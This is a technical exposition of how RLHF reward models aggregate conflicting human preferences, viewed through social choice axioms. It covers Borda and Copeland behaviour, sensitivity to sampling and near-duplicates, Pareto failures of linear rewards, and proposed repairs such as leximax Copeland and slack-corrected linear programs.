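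When the counts are equal and the majorities give A>B>C, B overtakes A if B's margin over C exceeds A's margin over C plus twice A's margin over B. C overtakes B if A's margin over B exceeds A's margin over C plus twice B's margin over C. If every combination of margins is equally likely, each of these happens one time in twelve, so the failure occurs one time in six. Noothigattu and colleagues sampled vote shares this way and report that Bradley–Terry failed in 16.6% of cases.

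Comparing some pairs more often than others causes additional failures. Suppose 60% of voters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 75% prefer B to C. If annotators compare each pair equally often, A wins by 1.20 points to B's 1.15. B takes the lead once they compare B with C more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

Separability requires that if a rule ranks A above C on each of two datasets, it also does so on the merged dataset. Bradley–Terry meets this requirement when each dataset compares every pair equally often, because it then ranks by Borda score and Borda scores add up. It can fail when the counts are unequal. In a counterexample from Noothigattu and colleagues, A beats C by 6 to 4 in both datasets. One dataset also has C beating B by 100 to 1, and the other has B beating A by 100 to 1. Bradley–Terry ranks A above C on each dataset separately, but on the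 merged dataset the two lopsided results outweigh A's 12–8 lead and C ranks above A. They consider this behaviour sensible, which seems right. Still, a developer who buys comparisons from two suppliers can't assume that a ranking supported by both datasets will hold after merging.

### Missing pairs

The most extreme imbalance is to leave out a pair. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) discusses a population with the same three rankings as Profile 2. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the fit returns A>B>C, because the data contain none of the votes for C over A. By the same reasoning, leaving out A against B in Profile 2 gives B>C>A, and leaving out B against C gives C>A>B, so a data collector could make any of the three responses win by omitting one pair.

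Missing pairs can even reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose a third of voters hold each of the rankings A>B>D>C, C>A>B>D and D>C>A>B. All of them prefer A to B. If annotators compare only A with C, C with D and D with B, two thirds prefer C to A, two thirds prefer D to C and two thirds prefer B to D. The fitted scores rise by about 0.69 at each step from A to C to D to B, which puts B first and A last. This doesn't contradict the Pareto result above, whose condition requires direct comparisons between A and B.

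### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley–Terry model is false, minimising the loss in all these fits finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the votes. The distance is the KL divergence between the actual and predicted split of votes on each pair, averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

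There is no single best approximation to a population's preferences, because the best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair of responses is compared. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, however, any sampling scheme that links all the responses leads to the true scores given enough votes. So if rewards change under new sampling weights by more than chance would explain, that is evidence against the model.

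Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way to build a dataset that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. If preferred and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources, the correct score is

r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the preferred source and the rejected source produce y. They note that a developer can arrange this by using one generator for good answers and another for bad ones. But an exact fit to such data shows little about what people want. If the developer automatically labels a strong model's answers as better than a weak model's, the score measures how typical an answer is of the strong model, and no annotator has compared anything.

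### Near-duplicate responses

Uneven sampling is hard to avoid with language models because their responses to one prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each worded in many ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of wordings in a dataset depends as much on sampling and filtering as on human preference.

Suppose the responses to a prompt are B, C and several near-identical versions of A, and annotators compare all pairs equally often. In Profile 1, A and B tie when there are three versions of A, because C is then only one fifth of the responses. With four versions, A wins. Duplicating B instead can also help A, because it too makes C rarer. With four versions of B and one each of A and C, A comes first.

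A developer can pool the votes for exact copies before training. For near-copies, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a requirement called robustness to approximate clones. They represent each response as a point in space. For text, the point could be an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts lie close together. Let r be the rewards fitted to a set of responses, and r′ the rewards after adding a new response x′ within distance ε of an existing response x. Both fits use the exact vote shares of the population, so sampling error plays no part. For every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there must be an ε > 0 small enough that

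- the two near-copies get similar rewards: |r′(x) − r′(x′)| ≤ δ;
- no existing response z changes much: |r′(z) − r(z)| ≤ δ.

Classical clone independence protects only the choice of winner, whereas this definition protects every reward.

Standard Bradley–Terry training fails the requirement even when the new response is an exact copy. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues uses noisy annotators, 40% of whom tend to rank the responses A>B>C, 30% C>A>B and 30% B>C>A. A initially has the highest Borda score, 1.59, and B has 1.50. Adding a copy of C raises B's score to 2.14 and A's to 2.04, so B then ranks first.

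### Weighting responses by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues repair the loss by giving each response y a weight w(y), the share of the whole response space that lies nearer to y than to any other response in the data. The weighted loss is

L(r) = −Σ w(y)·w(z)·P(y≻z)·log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2)·Σ w(y)·r(y)².

The paper illustrates the weights with three responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a unit square. Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, respectively. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9,1) changes the weights as follows.

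| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1,0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1,1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9,1) | – | 0.395 |

The near-copy takes most of the original's weight, but their combined weight is 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the original had alone. How they divide it hardly matters, because annotators treat the two responses almost alike. As the copy moves closer to the original, the combined weight approaches 0.375 and the other responses return to their earlier weights.

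The proof assumes that each annotator's own rewards change gradually with distance, so a near-copy has almost the same vote shares as the original, and adding it barely changes the loss. The penalty term curves the loss enough that this small change moves its minimum by at most a constant times √ε. The constant depends on the other responses in the data, so there is no universal distance below which a duplicate is harmless.

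The weighted loss ranks responses by Σ w(z)·P(y≻z), so it replaces the sampled opponents with opponents spread evenly over the response space. The one-fifth threshold for Profile 1 now applies to w(C). If A, B and C each account for a third of the space, B wins, and close copies of A don't change that because they share A's third. If C accounts for only a tenth, A wins with or without copies. The repair makes the result stable when copies are added, but dependent on how much space C occupies in the embedding.

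Halpern and colleagues similarly note that the guarantee depends on the choice of embedding, distance measure and reference space. An embedding may place "this drug is safe" close to "this drug is not safe", although annotators would judge them very differently. The method would then treat two opposite answers as near-copies. Conversely, a garbled answer that lies far from all the others might have a large region to itself and count heavily as an opponent, even if no model would write anything else in that region.

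### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested both losses on answers to one prompt, "Describe Paris". A small language model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then judged pairs of descriptions while playing three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
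| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

One dataset drew its descriptions from these three topics. The other added a fourth topic, restaurants, which was a near-copy of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. The reward models were neural networks that took embeddings of the descriptions as input.

With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset and art had the highest on the dataset with restaurants. The Borda scores predict this switch. If each simulated annotator followed the stated tastes exactly, romance would lead art 1.1 points to 1.0 with three topics, and art would lead romance 1.7 to 1.5 after a second food topic was added. With the weighted loss, the average rewards for the three topics were roughly the same on both datasets.

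The experiment shows that near-duplicates can change the winner in a trained network as well as in theory, and that the weighting can prevent this. The majorities among the three topics form a cycle, so neither romance nor art is clearly the right winner, and the experiment demonstrates instability. It is weak evidence about how much this matters in practice, because no people took part and the researchers chose the topics and tastes to produce the effect. They say that ordinary answers to this prompt might not divide so sharply into topics, and that the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

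### Leaderboards of models

Procaccia and colleagues note that the candidates can also be the models that write the answers. A leaderboard that fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes between models has the same weaknesses as a reward model. Suppose A, B and C in Profile 1 are three chatbots. If the leaderboard compares every pair equally often, B ranks first. But if A's developer enters three more versions that are nearly indistinguishable from the original, A and its copies share first place, even though no user's opinion has changed. With only the original three models, the leaderboard's operator could produce the same reversal by comparing A and B with C less often. To judge such a ranking, a reader needs to know how often each pair of models was compared and which entries are variants of one another.

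### Checks on a preference dataset

A developer can begin by counting how often each response, or type of response, is compared with each of the others. If the responses fall into groups with no comparisons between them, the votes don't determine how the groups rank against one another. In many datasets each response appears in only one pair, so any wider ranking comes from how the network generalises. Procaccia and colleagues suggest clustering similar responses and treating each cluster as one candidate, which gives more votes per pair.

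A developer with a reasonably complete pairwise matrix can check, without refitting anything, whether the order of A and B depends on which opponents they are compared with. If A does at least as well as B against every response, counting each response as scoring one half against itself, no choice of opponents can put B above A. Otherwise, some choice will. In Profile 1, B does better than A against C but worse against A and B, so their order depends on the opponents. A and B both do at least as well as C against every response, so C stays last however the opponents are sampled.

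When the order depends on the opponents, the next step is to refit the reward model under other plausible weights. To imitate an opponent distribution q, the developer weights each vote between y and z by q(y)·q(z)/n(y, z), where n(y, z) is the number of votes on that pair. Useful choices for q include equal weight for every cluster, the response frequencies of the base model, and those of the trained policy. In Profile 1, halving C's share from a third to a sixth puts A first. Refitting on random resamples of the votes shows how much the scores would vary by chance, so that the developer doesn't mistake noise for an effect of the weights.

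The developer should also merge near-duplicates and refit, using several distance cut-offs and preferably more than one embedding. A single cut-off may merge answers that annotators would distinguish. If the top response changes under any of these checks, collecting more labels in the same way won't settle which response should win, because it only makes the estimate of the same weighted average more precise. The developer then has to decide which opponents should count, or use a rule that doesn't depend on how often each pair appears.

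## Checking unanimity when the reward must generalise

The Borda result also assumes that the model can give each response any score without affecting the others. No real reward model can do this, because it scores every response with the same parameters. Sharing parameters lets the model score responses nobody has judged, but it also means that raising one score changes others. As a result, even when every voter prefers one response to another, the fitted reward may be lower for the preferred response, which violates Pareto optimality.

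### Why the Borda result does not carry over

Suppose each response y has a list of d numbers x_y, called its features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them,

r(y) = ⟨θ, x_y⟩.

The brackets mean that we multiply each feature by its weight in θ and add up the results. Training changes only the weights. A neural reward model has this form if the developer trains only its last layer and freezes the rest of the network. The features are then the network's embedding of the response.

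With free scores, the loss is at its minimum when predicted support equals actual support for every response. With shared weights and equal comparison counts, the condition is

Σ x_y · (predicted support for y − Borda score of y) = 0,

where the sum runs over all responses. This gives one equation per feature instead of one per response. The model can therefore predict too much support for one response if errors on other responses cancel it out.

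Profile 1 shows the effect. Suppose there is a single feature, and the three responses have the values 0, 1 and 2. The fitted ranking then depends on which response has which value.

| Feature values | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|
| C = 0, B = 1, A = 2 | A>B>C |
| A = 0, C = 1, B = 2 | B>C>A |
| C = 0, A = 1, B = 2 | B>A>C |

The votes are the same in all three rows, but only the last row gives the Borda order. A single weight can only rank the responses in increasing or decreasing order of the feature, so in each case it cannot produce four of the six possible rankings.

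### Voters and rewards as directions

Ge and colleagues, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call this setting linear social choice. Each voter has a vector of weights and ranks the responses by the weighted sum of their features. A ranking is feasible if some vector of weights produces it without ties. The voters submit feasible rankings, and the rule must return a feasible ranking. For a fixed number of features, the number of feasible rankings of m responses grows at most like a power of m, far slower than m!, the total number of rankings.

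Pareto optimality keeps its usual meaning here. Pairwise majority consistency applies only when the majority ranking is feasible, which it sometimes isn't. An example from Ge and colleagues has three features and seven responses. Six of the responses have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others, and the seventh has ¼ on all three. Each of three voters cares mainly about a different feature and ranks the seventh response second, so it beats every other response by a majority. But a linear reward gives it a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is always less than the largest weight in absolute size, so one of the other six always scores higher. A linear reward cannot give the single highest score to a response that lies between the others, even when both Borda and the Condorcet methods would elect it as a compromise.

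In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles as voters. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, uses a list of such principles to guide comparisons between responses, and each principle can count as a voter with some weight. Pareto optimality then requires a higher reward for a response that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the linear model more realistic for a few principles than for a crowd of annotators, and it fits the hypothesis that language models represent some high-level concepts as directions in their embeddings. Unanimity also matters more with principles, because a handful of them will often agree on a pair of responses, while hundreds of annotators rarely will.

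### A unanimous preference that training reverses

Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The theorem covers every convex loss that never rises as the preferred response's lead grows, provided the loss can fall below its value at a tie. This includes the logistic loss of Bradley–Terry, the exponential loss and the hinge loss. The theorem also covers any strictly convex loss, such as squared loss. Pairwise majority consistency already fails with free scores, as Profile 1 shows, but the failure of Pareto optimality is new to the linear case. It can occur even when annotators compare every pair equally often and every voter's ranking is feasible.

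The counterexample starts with three responses, A, B and C, with feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The first feature could be the amount of detail and the second the warmth of tone. Suppose 60% of voters value both equally and rank A>B>C. The other 40% want less detail, don't care about tone, and rank C>B>A.

We now add a near-copy of each response. A′ and B′ have 0.01 less detail than A and B. C′ has 0.01 less detail than C and 0.02 more warmth, so both groups prefer C′ to C. The 60% rank A>A′>B>B′>C′>C and the 40% rank C′>C>B′>B>A′>A. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives a weight of about 0.259 to detail and 0.024 to tone.

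| Response | Features | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3.0 | 0.542 |
| A′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.8 | 0.540 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2.6 | 0.283 |
| B′ | (0.99, 1) | 2.4 | 0.281 |
| C′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 2.6 | −0.002 |
| C | (0, 0) | 1.6 | 0 |

C′ ties for third place under Borda but comes last under the fitted reward, below a response that nobody prefers to it. Minimising the loss doesn't find a linear reward that respects unanimity, although one exists. Equal weights on the two features reproduce the majority's ranking exactly.

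Nobody objects to a warmer tone, yet the model gives warmth almost no weight. The two groups rank the original three responses in opposite orders, so the loss is lowest when the responses' scores are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. Going from B to A adds one unit of detail, while going from C to B adds one unit of detail and one of warmth, so the two steps can be equal only if warmth has no weight. The near-copies repeat each of these disputed comparisons four times and add three comparisons between a response and its own copy. A response and its copy are so similar that the model predicts a nearly 50–50 split whatever the weights, so these three comparisons have little influence on the fit.

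Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the model's weights. If all voters agreed, larger weights would keep lowering the loss, and the weights could grow until even the closest pairs were in the right order. Disputed comparisons keep the weights small, because a model that predicts 99% support where the vote is 60–40 incurs a large loss. When the disputed comparisons cover every direction in the feature space, they limit the total size of the weights much as an explicit cap would. Within that limit, common comparisons and comparisons between responses that are far apart have the most influence on the weights.

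Their simplest example has one voter and an explicit cap that restricts θ to length 1. The voter cares mostly about the second feature and slightly about the first. Response a is at (1, 0), b is at (0, 0), and c is very close to b, with slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. The voter prefers c to b. But a is far from both b and c along the first feature, so under the cap, the lowest loss comes from putting nearly all the weight on that feature. This ranks c below b, reversing the voter's preference.

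In the six-response example, the reversed pair differ in reward by only 0.002, which would barely change a policy's behaviour. If C′ were ten times as far from C, at (−0.1, 0.2), the fitted reward would rank it above C. The reversal can be larger when there are more disputed comparisons. Suppose the data contain a thousand near-identical wordings of each of A, B and C, and a single C′ at (−1, 2). Everyone clearly prefers C′ to C, but its reward is about 0.24 lower. At β = 10, training would cut the ratio of C′ to C to about a tenth of what it was in the base model.

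The original proof contains a small error. It shifts C′ by (−ε, δε), with δ < 1, and gives the larger group the weights (1, 1). Under those weights, C′ ranks below C, which contradicts the ranking the proof assigns to the group. Weights (1, t) with t > 1/δ produce the intended ranking, so the theorem stands. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) also reports an incorrect parameter value in the proof and says it can be corrected. The example above avoids the problem because C′ gains more warmth than it loses detail.

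### Would a richer model help?

Real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum, so Hollender and Kraiczy also considered more complex rewards while keeping the voters linear. They prove that both axioms can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree k. The proof needs k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

The construction uses two principles, one with two thirds of the weight that favours more of feature x, and one with the remaining third that favours more of feature y. Among most of the responses, any increase in x comes with a larger decrease in y. A reward of −x − y therefore ranks them as the heavier principle does, even though it penalises both features. The responses are placed so that this reward gives each of them exactly the score it would get in an unconstrained fit, and there are enough of them that no other polynomial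 of the same degree can do so. The construction then adds a near-copy of one response with slightly more of both x and y. Both principles favour the copy, but the fitted reward gives it a lower score than the original.

A similar argument covers neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. For every fixed width of at least two, Pareto optimality can fail under some bound on the parameters. The proof uses a number of responses that grows roughly as the cube of the width.

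Each theorem fixes the size of the model and then constructs a dataset on which that model violates unanimity, so the theorems don't show that a large model will fail on a given dataset. If a network can score all the training responses independently, the Borda result applies to those responses, and unanimity holds on them when every pair is compared equally often. The theorems assume frozen features, whereas developers often train the whole network. The theorems also concern the exact minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the theorems extend to deeper networks over frozen embeddings and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Since the datasets are deliberate constructions, they give little evidence of how often the failure occurs.

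Even a flexible reward model can rank every unanimous training pair correctly and still misrank two responses that nobody has compared, when everyone would prefer the same one.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that richer features can even make aggregation harder. They start from the excess loss, which is how far a reward model's loss lies above that of a model that knows every vote share exactly. They prove that it is the sum of two parts:

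- The embedding loss comes from responses that the features can't tell apart. It is the average KL divergence between the true vote shares and the shares that remain after averaging over indistinguishable responses.
- The agreement cost is the average KL divergence between those averaged shares and the reward model's predictions. It can't be zero if the averaged shares form a cycle, because no single score per response can reproduce one.

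In one example, two thirds of voters prefer response 1 to response 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. If the features can't distinguish 1 from 3, the model must predict an even split between them, which causes an embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three, the embedding loss is zero, but the cycle becomes visible and causes an agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic votes and on three real datasets: joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. As the number of embedding dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number, and they conclude that the best number depends on the dataset.

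If finer features only add distinctions to coarser ones, the lowest possible total loss can't rise, because a model with the finer features can still assign the scores that were best for the coarser ones. In the three-response example, the best fit gives all three responses equal scores with either set of features, so the total loss is the same and only its division into two parts changes. If the total does rise, there must be another cause, such as incomplete fitting or features that don't simply refine one another. The division is still useful to a developer, because better features can reduce the embedding loss but can't remove a real cycle among the voters.

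### Rules that use only majority directions

If minimising a loss over vote shares fails, a developer might keep only the direction of each majority. Ge and colleagues show that a loss computed from these directions satisfies pairwise majority consistency in the linear setting. When the majority ranking is feasible, scaling up weights that produce it drives the loss towards its lowest possible value. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, which keeps its loss above that value.

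When the reward must be linear, every rule that uses only which option in each pair the majority prefers violates unanimity (Pareto optimality) for some profile. The linear restriction causes this failure, since Copeland's rule uses only the same information and satisfies unanimity when each option can be scored independently.

The proof uses four features and nine responses. Eight of the responses have 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest, and the ninth, c*, has 1/5 on all four. There are five voters, and c* beats every other response by a majority. As in the three-feature example, no linear reward can put c* first, so the rule must place at least one other response above it. For each response the rule might place above c*, Ge and colleagues construct a profile with the same majority directions in which all five voters prefer c* to that response. Because the rule uses only majority directions,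 it returns the same ranking for all these profiles, and that ranking violates unanimity in at least one of them.

### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

A rule that also knows which preferences are unanimous can satisfy both axioms. Ge and colleagues propose leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which builds a ranking from the top down:

1. Count how many rivals each response beats by a majority, and list every unanimous preference.
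2. Take the response with the most wins. Check whether some θ puts it first while respecting all the unanimous preferences. If none does, try the response with the next most wins, and continue until one passes.
3. Fix that response in first place and repeat the search for second place, keeping the first place and the unanimous preferences as constraints.
4. Continue to the last place, and return a θ that produces the completed ranking.

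Each check tries to find a θ that scores the higher response in each required pair at least 1 above the lower one, by solving a linear program, which computers can do efficiently. The number of programs grows at most in proportion to m². In the six-response example, the responses have 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. The majority's ranking is feasible, so the rule returns it, with C′ above C.

The rule also ranks a response first if more than half the voters do, and a winner stays first when a voter moves it up. It fails reinforcement for rankings, which Kemeny's method still satisfies when restricted to feasible rankings. The restricted Kemeny method also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but it can violate unanimity. Adding the unanimous preferences as constraints makes it fail reinforcement too.

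Leximax Copeland depends on information that ordinary preference data don't contain. Every observed preference looks unanimous when only one annotator labels each pair, while one careless label among many can remove a unanimity constraint. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the majorities and unanimous preferences by sampling, or fitting a weight vector to each voter's answers and inferring a full ranking from it. Their guarantee also requires every voter's ranking to be feasible, because otherwise there may be no θ that respects all the unanimous preferences.

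The procedure determines the order of the responses but only loosely constrains the gaps between their scores. Any θ that produces the ranking is acceptable, and doubling θ leaves the ranking unchanged. A policy trained on these scores depends on the size of the gaps, so the developer has to set them by some other means.

### Spreading comparisons evenly

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. With linear voters and a linear reward, the effect of a comparison between two responses depends only on the difference between their feature vectors. Its direction determines who prefers which response, and its length affects how much the comparison contributes to the loss.

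In an ideal dataset, comparisons cover all directions uniformly and every difference has the same length. If at least two voters have different directions, minimising the loss on such a dataset satisfies Pareto optimality for every possible pair of responses, including pairs absent from the data. This holds for the logistic loss and many other convex losses.

The proof relies on symmetry. For a reward vector θ of a given length, each voter's loss depends only on the angle between θ and the voter's direction, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose θ went against a change that every voter would welcome. Turning θ towards that change without altering its length would reduce its angle to every voter's direction and so lower every voter's loss. The original θ therefore could not have been the minimum.

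The difference vectors must have equal lengths as well as evenly spread directions. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with two weighted voters in which the directions are uniform but the lengths vary, and unanimity fails again. A developer can make the lengths equal by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. Spreading the directions is harder and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting more of them. The theorem applies to a continuous, perfectly uniform dataset and doesn't establish how many real comparisons would be enough.

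The meaning of "uniform" also depends on the embedding. If a developer rescales one feature, directions that were evenly spread no longer are.

Even the ideal dataset does not give pairwise majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If two groups of voters have different directions, the axiom requires the reward to match the first group's direction exactly when that group has 51% of the voters, and to switch completely to the second group's direction if the first falls to 49%. A compromise that shifts gradually with the shares seems more reasonable in many applications. Their argument also applies to named principles, because few developers would want a small change in the weight of brevity to make the reward ignore every other principle.

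### Letting individual scores depart from the linear model

Nasipuri and colleagues ask how far the scores must depart from a linear reward to satisfy the axioms. They add a separate correction, called slack, to each response:

r(y) = ⟨θ, x_y⟩ + ε_y.

A single linear program finds the θ and corrections ε_y that minimise the total correction, Σ|ε_y|. The preferred response in each unanimous or majority pair must lead by at least a margin η, and each weight in θ must lie between −1 and 1.

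If the majorities contain a cycle, the program can't satisfy them all. Nasipuri and colleagues order the responses by number of defeats, fewest first, and drop every majority that goes against this order. They prove that this never drops a unanimous preference or any of a Condorcet winner's victories. The corrected rewards therefore satisfy Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, without assuming that the voters are linear. In Profile 2, each response has one defeat, so a tie-break decides which majorities to drop.

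The six-response example needs no slack if η is at most 0.01, because equal weights of 1 satisfy every constraint. In general, the total slack is at most η·⌊m²/4⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The bound comes from ignoring the features and spacing the scores η apart. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases where the features are too close together to separate the responses, and the total slack is at least half this bound. They emphasise that the total stays bounded as m grows if η shrinks in proportion to 1/m². This happens because the required gaps shrink, so a small total doesn't by itself show that the linear model fits well.

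A larger limitation is that the corrections belong to particular responses. A new response has features but no correction, so only θ can score it, and θ alone may violate the axioms. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty, λ times the total amount by which θ alone falls short of the required margins. Its total slack is at most the smaller of

η·⌊m²/4⌋ + λη·(number of required pairs)

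and

(η + Δ√d)·⌊m²/4⌋,

where Δ is the largest distance between the features of two responses in a required pair. Raising λ makes θ more accurate at the cost of larger corrections, but only up to the second limit.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic. Each trial combined 500 such rankings, with 2,000 statements and 768 features. The table shows how often θ alone reversed a required preference, with Bradley–Terry fitted to the same features for comparison.

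| Method | All required pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack with penalty on θ | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The paper describes the drop in violations from 17.51% to 1.39% as a 16.12% reduction, but that is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is about 92%. The total slack in the first version was about 0.002. Ignoring the features would have required at most 0.02, so the features accounted for most of the fit.

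Most of the improvement comes from majority pairs, which Bradley–Terry isn't designed to get right because it fits vote shares. On unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry was wrong only 2.24% of the time. This is some evidence that violations of unanimity occur on real votes but are uncommon, though five voters agree far more often than a large group would. The percentages include pairs that the programs used as constraints, so they don't measure how well θ ranks new statements. A linear reward with 768 weights has considerable freedom to fit only 500 short rankings.

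### Separate rewards for separate principles

When the voters are a few named principles, it is simpler to train one reward model per principle, using only that principle's comparisons, and add the rewards with positive weights. If one response scores higher than another on every principle's reward, it also scores higher on the sum, even if neither response appears in any comparison. This holds for any type of model, not only linear ones.

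The guarantee covers the fitted rewards, so it fails if one of them ranks a pair incorrectly under its own principle. The one-voter example shows that this can happen without any disagreement if training caps the weights. The developer also has to choose how much each principle counts and put the rewards on a common scale, which a joint fit would do implicitly. When each annotator labels only a few pairs, there is too little data to fit separate rewards, so the developer has to check unanimity on the joint model. The most direct check is to collect several votes on each held-out pair and count how often the reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

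## Making a reward model follow majorities

A reward model fitted to vote shares puts B first in Profile 1, even though most voters prefer A to B. A developer who wants the model to follow the majority can change either the labels or the loss. Both approaches keep a single score per response, so neither can represent a cycle.

### Majority-vote labels

The common method is to ask several annotators about each pair, keep only the majority answer as the pair's label, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to these labels. In Profile 1, the labels are A over B, A over C and B over C, and the fitted ranking is A>B>C.

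The proof of the Borda theorem still works when every vote share is 1 or 0. A response's Borda score is then the number of rivals it beats by a majority, so the reward model ranks responses by Copeland's rule. That rule gives a three-way tie in Profile 2. All three responses therefore get the same reward, and training doesn't change how often the base model produces each one.

Majority labels also make the result less sensitive to which responses annotators compare. With vote shares, B overtakes A in Profile 1 once C makes up more than a fifth of the opponents. With majority labels, A stays first for any mix of opponents, because it beats all of them. The mix still matters when the majorities form a cycle.

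A wins all its comparisons, so the loss has no minimum without the penalty (λ/2)·Σ r(y)². With λ = 0.1, the scores of A, B and C are about 1.76, 0 and −1.76, and with λ = 0.01 they are about 3.39, 0 and −3.39. Changing λ keeps the order set by the votes but changes the gaps between scores, which affects how strongly the policy favours A.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments deliberately reduce vote shares to majority labels, treating the split as noise. They cite reviews and critiques as well as training papers, so their claim describes a general practice and doesn't establish what any particular company does now. Early users of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had only combined labels, so they could not have fitted a reward model to the vote shares.

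### One annotator per pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the link with Copeland's rule to explain why RLHF works well in practice although it violates many axioms. They assume that exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses to a prompt, and that different annotators may label different pairs. Every vote share is then 1 or 0, so ordinary training ranks responses by Copeland's rule without a majority vote. They conclude that, under this assumption, ordinary training satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

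One argument against collecting a second label per pair is that it would double the cost of annotation. In a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. Cycles can occur if different people label different pairs.

The proof sets the slope of the loss to zero at a finite minimum, but no such minimum exists when a response wins all its comparisons, which is the case that Condorcet consistency is about. The penalty term closes this gap in the proof.

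A more serious limitation is that each "majority" in this theorem is one person's answer, so the rewards can follow the labels without following the majority of the population. If one randomly chosen annotator ranks all three responses in Profile 1, training reproduces her ranking, which is A>B>C with probability 60% and B>C>A with probability 40%. If a different random annotator labels each pair, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. B therefore comes first more often than A, although 60% of the population ranks A first.

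The theorem also assumes that the model fits each prompt separately. Suppose a thousand similar prompts each have an A-type, a B-type and a C-type answer, and one annotator labels each pair. If the network treats the prompts alike, the labels amount to about 600 votes for A over B, 600 for A over C and 1,000 for B over C. Minimising the loss then gives the Borda order, with B first. The network could keep the Copeland order only by memorising each prompt's labels, but developers train reward models to generalise.

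Pooling across prompts also weakens majority labels from small panels. A panel of three random annotators prefers A to B about 65% of the time. Averaged over many prompts, A scores 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30 and B scores 0.35 + 1.00 = 1.35, so B still comes first. With five annotators per pair, the 65% rises to 68% and A comes first, 1.37 to 1.32, though closer votes need larger panels.

For pairs with several annotators, Xiao and colleagues propose the loss

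L(r) = −Σ 1[P(y≻z) > ½] · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is majority labelling written as a loss. When every voter supplies a full ranking and each response has its own free score, they prove that the loss satisfies Pareto optimality, the majority criterion, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. For Pareto optimality, their proof shows only that a unanimously preferred response never ranks below the other one. It in fact ranks strictly above it, because it beats every rival the other response beats and also beats that response itself. As with other losses, these guarantees can fail when responses share parameters.

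Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of ordinary RLHF "largely incidental", a result of developers saving money on labels, and acknowledge that their modified loss needs far more annotators. Their work is theoretical, and they don't test whether satisfying these axioms contributes to RLHF's success. A simpler explanation for that success is that annotators share a standard on many prompts, in which case Borda and Copeland give much the same ranking.

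### Smooth Copeland and Kemeny losses

An and colleagues keep the individual votes and change the loss. Let Δ = r(y) − r(z), and let v be +1 if the annotator prefers y and −1 if she prefers z. Their two losses for one vote are

soft Copeland: −v·s(Δ) + (λ/2)·Δ², where s(Δ) = tanh(k·(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)),

soft Kemeny: σ(−vΔ/τ).

The temperature τ controls how gradually one preference changes to the other, and k controls how quickly s levels off. The logistic loss keeps rising as the scores contradict a vote by a larger margin, whereas σ and s level off. B's unanimous win over C in Profile 1 therefore does less to raise B above A.

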